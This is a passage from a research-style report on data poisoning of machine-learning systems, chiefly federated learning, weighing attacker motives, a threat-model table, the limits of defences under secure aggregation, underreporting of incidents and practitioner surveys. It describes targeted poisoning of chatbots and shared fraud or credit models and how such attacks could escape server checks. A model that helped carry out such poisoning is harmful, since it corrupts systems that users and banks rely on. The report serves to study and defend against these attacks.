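Most of these attackers wanted one particular result. A spammer gains nothing if Gmail also misfiles other people's mail, and a wristband seller gains nothing if a chatbot also gives bad advice about phones. General damage could even hurt them, because people might abandon the service they use to reach customers. People who attack for money therefore have good reason to choose targeted attacks.

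The attackers also needed little knowledge of the model. Spammers knew that Gmail learned from clicks, and GEO vendors know that chatbots read web pages, but neither had to see any parameters. Whoever altered the antivirus samples did have to know which patterns the scanners searched for. Nightshade's developers needed detailed knowledge of image generators, but the artists who use it only have to run the program.

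General damage appeals mainly to protesters and people with a grievance. Poison Fountain's organisers want models to get worse, and if the ByteDance intern's former colleagues are right, he ruined entire training runs. In a survey of practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one participant wrote that a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data.

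Much of the research on federated learning nevertheless concerns untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company could use such an attack to gain an advantage by making a competitor's service slightly less accurate without the competitor finding out.

This works only if customers notice a loss that the operator overlooks. That is possible, since people may find one keyboard more irritating than another without being able to tell the operator why. But an operator that was losing customers would probably compare its product with the competitor's and see that its own could be better.

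The closest thing to an example comes from the antivirus industry, where altered samples caused conspicuous false alarms about particular programs rather than a small, general loss of accuracy.

A better reason to study untargeted attacks is that a rule that limits their damage also limits the damage from ordinary malfunctions, which some phones will have whether or not anyone attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that deliberate corruption and malfunctions pose the same problem for a server checking for bad updates.

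### From other systems to federated ones

Whether these attackers would attack a federated model depends on whether they would gain from changing it, whether they could control enough clients and whether anyone would notice. The answers are very different for a keyboard that suggests the next word and for a model that several banks train together to detect fraud or assess borrowers.

| Attacker and target | Would it pay? | Enough clients? | Would anyone notice? |
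|---|---|---|---|
| Seller or propagandist, keyboard | Hardly | At a price | Perhaps not, if the phrase is rare |
| Prankster, keyboard | In amusement | Possibly, with volunteers | Yes, that is the aim |
| Protester, keyboard | Only with a grievance against it | Possibly, with volunteers | Yes, if the damage is large |
| Fraudster, shared fraud model | Yes | Only indirectly, as a bank's customer | Yes, once victims complain |
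| Member bank, shared credit model | Yes | Yes, it is a client | Perhaps never |
| Operator's employee, either model | Depends on the grievance | Needs none | Perhaps after months |

A seller could make a keyboard suggest a brand name, but people can ignore the suggestion. Buying enough phones to make up 0.01 per cent of Gboard's smallest training group would cost about 2,000 dollars. That is almost four times what one GEO vendor charges per keyword per quarter to influence chatbots, which can give customers reasons to buy. A government could afford the phones, but it can't fit a story about secret biological laboratories into a one-word suggestion. Criminals who already control hijacked phones do not need the shared model because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues note, they could directly change how an app behaves on those phones.

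Pranksters would probably lose patience with a federated system like Gboard's. Tay replied at once, so users could try a trick, see whether it worked and post a screenshot. Training a Gboard model takes weeks, and Google tests it before release.

Protesters could avoid the cost of phones, on which Shejwalkar and colleagues partly base their limits, because volunteers already own them. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, while 0.1 per cent of Gboard's largest training group is only about 16,600 phones. If the volunteers typed misleading text without altering the software, their phones would also pass any check for fake devices. However, in the 2021 simulations, norm bounding kept the loss of accuracy to about one point when 0.1 per cent of participants poisoned their data. Protesters would also need a grievance, and there is no sign that Gboard has provoked anything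 like the artists' anger at image generators.

A fraud model is a much more attractive target. Hershkovitz names making fraud detectors overlook illegal payments as a goal of criminal poisoning, although he gives no example. Suppose a gang attempts 1,000 fraudulent payments of 500 dollars each and the model blocks 90 per cent of them. The gang gets 50,000 dollars. If poisoning reduced the blocking rate for this kind of payment to 50 per cent, the gang would get 250,000 dollars, and the model's overall accuracy might hardly change.

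The gang can't join the federation, because only banks can be clients. But it can open accounts at those banks, as spammers did at Hotmail, and try to get misleading payments recorded as legitimate. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data from organisations' customers had a negligible effect, but they tested only untargeted attacks. The gang would need to change how the model classifies just one unusual kind of payment, for which the banks might have few honest examples. If the attack succeeded, victims would complain, the banks would relabel the payments as fraud, and the next round of training would start to correct the model.

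Banks take longer to discover mistakes in a credit model, since a borrower may not default for years, and some mistakes they never discover. If the model wrongly rejects an applicant, the bank makes no loan and never learns that the applicant would have repaid it. A dishonest member could exploit this by sending updates that make the shared model reject certain reliable borrowers, such as self-employed people in one region, and then using a private model to lend to them itself. This resembles the scheme of the hypothetical contractor who keeps competitors' bids out of a customer's inbox.

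The dishonest bank would profit from each borrower it diverted, and its partners would see only that they were approving slightly fewer loans. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the legal risk is considerable. But of the attackers considered here, a member bank has the best combination of motive, access and ability to hide the attack, which would be targeted.

An employee of the company that runs the federation could attack it without controlling any clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an insider who could control a tenth or more of the clients could probably control the server too, which puts the attack outside the scope of most research on malicious clients. Norm bounding would not help if someone altered the server's training code, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did with his team's code.

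### Gmail's defences under secure aggregation

Bursztein's advice on false reports is meant for companies that can see who reported what. Secure aggregation hides this from the server, but some of his defences would still work.

The operator still has the finished model, so it can compare each new model with the previous one and test it on a golden dataset. Good test cases are harder to find, though. Gmail's engineers can collect real spam, but a keyboard's operator uses federated learning to avoid collecting what people type. Its tests are therefore likely to miss unusual phrases, which a targeted attacker would prefer.

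A federated server could only partly enforce a cap on each user's contribution. It can limit how often a phone takes part, since it has to know which phones it is communicating with, but it cannot check how many examples an update is based on. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset is a highly effective defence against data poisoning, though under secure aggregation a modified phone could ignore the limit.

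One solution is to ignore how many examples clients claim to hold and weight all clients equally. In the earlier example with three clients, C claimed to hold 800 examples, and its update of −0.5 moved the parameter from 2.0 down to 1.7. With equal weights, the same update would leave the parameter at about 2.17, so the model would still improve a little. But C could compensate with a larger update, such as −4.0. To prevent that, the system would need a trusted execution environment or a cryptographic proof that each update is small enough.

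Defences that compare users with each other would not work, because the server sees only one total. It could not group accounts that vote alike, as researchers did at the unnamed mail service, or discard everything from a user who is often wrong, as Meta's researchers did. The server could compare groups of phones instead. If it divided 6,500 phones into 65 groups of 100, it would get 65 totals and could drop any that looked suspicious. But each person's update would then be hidden among 99 others instead of 6,499. Also, if 0.1 per cent of the phones were malicious, they could spoil six or seven groups, and dropping those would discard about a tenth of the honest updates.

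Secure aggregation also makes the damage harder to repair. If Google discovers that 10,000 accounts filed false reports, it can delete the reports and retrain the filter. A federated server that has kept no individual updates can't subtract one phone's contribution. It can only go back to a version of the model from before the attack, if someone can work out when the attack began.

### Attacks that nobody reports

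Known cases are a poor sample of all attacks. Suppose there were 20 pranks and 80 quiet attacks in one year. If 18 pranks made the news, while operators noticed and disclosed only two quiet attacks, pranks would make up nine tenths of the known cases but only a fifth of all attacks.

Companies have reasons not to disclose attacks. Google, for example, has published little about attacks on Gmail's filter since 2018. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, experts warned that reports could leak confidential data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

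Companies can also find it hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware became too common in its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

European law may eventually bring more cases to light. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents since August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short if an attacker corrupts a system gradually. Even when the reporting duty is fully in force, attacks that no one recognises as serious incidents will go unreported.

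Some writers overcount attacks. Hershkovitz claims that several recent poisoning incidents on public model repositories "have been traced" to contractors and other state proxies. He names none of them, and his footnote lists laboratory studies, research surveys and a law article.

Targeted attackers usually try to stay hidden, so there are probably more of them than the known cases suggest. The finding that most attackers want a particular result therefore seems fairly safe. But a company that slowly made a competitor's model less accurate would also stay hidden, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

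### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach people whose employers would never publish an incident. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, suggested that Tay's fame might be the reason, and one financial company mentioned the chatbot by name. The answers show which attacks organisations feared, but not how often those attacks happen. One security analyst was more concerned about phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

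Grosse and colleagues did ask about incidents in their 2022 survey. Of 139 practitioners, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but few described an attack on machine learning:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other attacks unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

One of the poisoning reports is the labelling sabotage, and the other is a vague remark about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". Two of the evasion reports concerned errors by self-driving cars that the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and one person declined to take part, citing confidentiality. Even in a random sample, two poisoning reports among 139 people would fit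 a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the questions. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Grosse, Backes and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners often confuse attacks on machine learning with unrelated security threats. The 2022 survey tested for this by including an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants considered it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still rated it highly.

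Those who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, suggests that limited access is common. Of 271 practitioners, 72 per cent said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 7 per cent said the data was public.

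Researchers usually assume much more access than this. Of 16 poisoning papers that the 2023 survey used for comparison, 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Fewer than 11 per cent of the practitioners got between 10 and 30 per cent of their data from public sources. Most of the others who answered used either less public data or a great deal more. Researchers studying federated learning made a similar mistake about the share of malicious clients.

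But the practitioners may be more exposed than their answers suggest. A mail provider could truthfully reply that outsiders have no access to its training data, even though its filter learns from every click on "not spam". Almost half of the practitioners also adapted models from someone else, who could have poisoned them.

There is little newer evidence. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still described documented attacks on AI systems in operation as relatively few, and wrote that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers. However, the studies they cite for this preference are from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence of how attackers behave now.

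### Do most companies need specially hardened models?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies do not need robust models, which are specially trained to withstand attacks. Robust models are expensive and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the protection has to be worth the extra mistakes.

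They express this as a simple equation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A and fails whenever someone attacks it, a share p of all inputs are attacks, and a robust model is less accurate by z. If every mistake costs the same and the robust model costs no more to train, it is worth using only if:

$$z < A\,p$$

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model may be at most 0.95 points less accurate. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ greatly, for example when a bank lends money to a criminal who moves it abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes:

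$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

With r at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model would be worthwhile even if it were 47 points less accurate. The case against robust models therefore depends on attacks being both rare and limited in the damage they do.

Raff and colleagues judge that the probability of poisoning is close to zero for an average company. They recommend cheaper precautions, such as cryptographically signing each training example and its label so that the company can detect later changes. They also suggest keeping old versions of the data to go back to, and having people approve each update, which they believe would have helped with Tay. The known cases partly support their view, since Google's advice on false reports and Microsoft's changes to its antivirus signatures were ordinary engineering and didn't require a robust model.

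However, their selection of cases makes poisoning look rarer than it is. They took most of their examples from MITRE's list and left out any attack that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay. This rule would also exclude spammers who hire people to click "not spam" and a resident who reports imaginary accidents. They then report finding no example of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the model. They make the opposite mistake in their introduction, where they call it an attack when Google's software labelled two Black people as gorillas, although the headline of the article they cite calls this a mistake by Google.

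The equation also suits evasion better than poisoning. An evasion attacker has to craft every malicious input, so it makes sense to count attacks as a share of inputs. But a single poisoning campaign can change the model's answers to thousands of innocent users.

Signatures would have prevented few of the known attacks, because they protect data only after a company has collected it. Spammers, GEO vendors and drivers with fake cars supplied data that was already false when it was collected. Raff and colleagues concede that an attacker could also corrupt the source of the data or get a job as a labeller. In federated learning, a dishonest client could sign its own false examples, and the server would never receive those examples.

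Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others. A fraud or credit model that banks train together falls under the exception for banks, and perhaps also the one for suppliers if one company runs the model for the others. Raff and colleagues also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

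A sudden increase in profit can have the same effect. Bursztein writes that when the price of bitcoin passed 10,000 dollars in late 2017, people rushed to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Thousands watched online tutorials on how to mine there. Google had not foreseen how large the problem would become, but its existing system for detecting unusual activity helped it bring the abuse under control.
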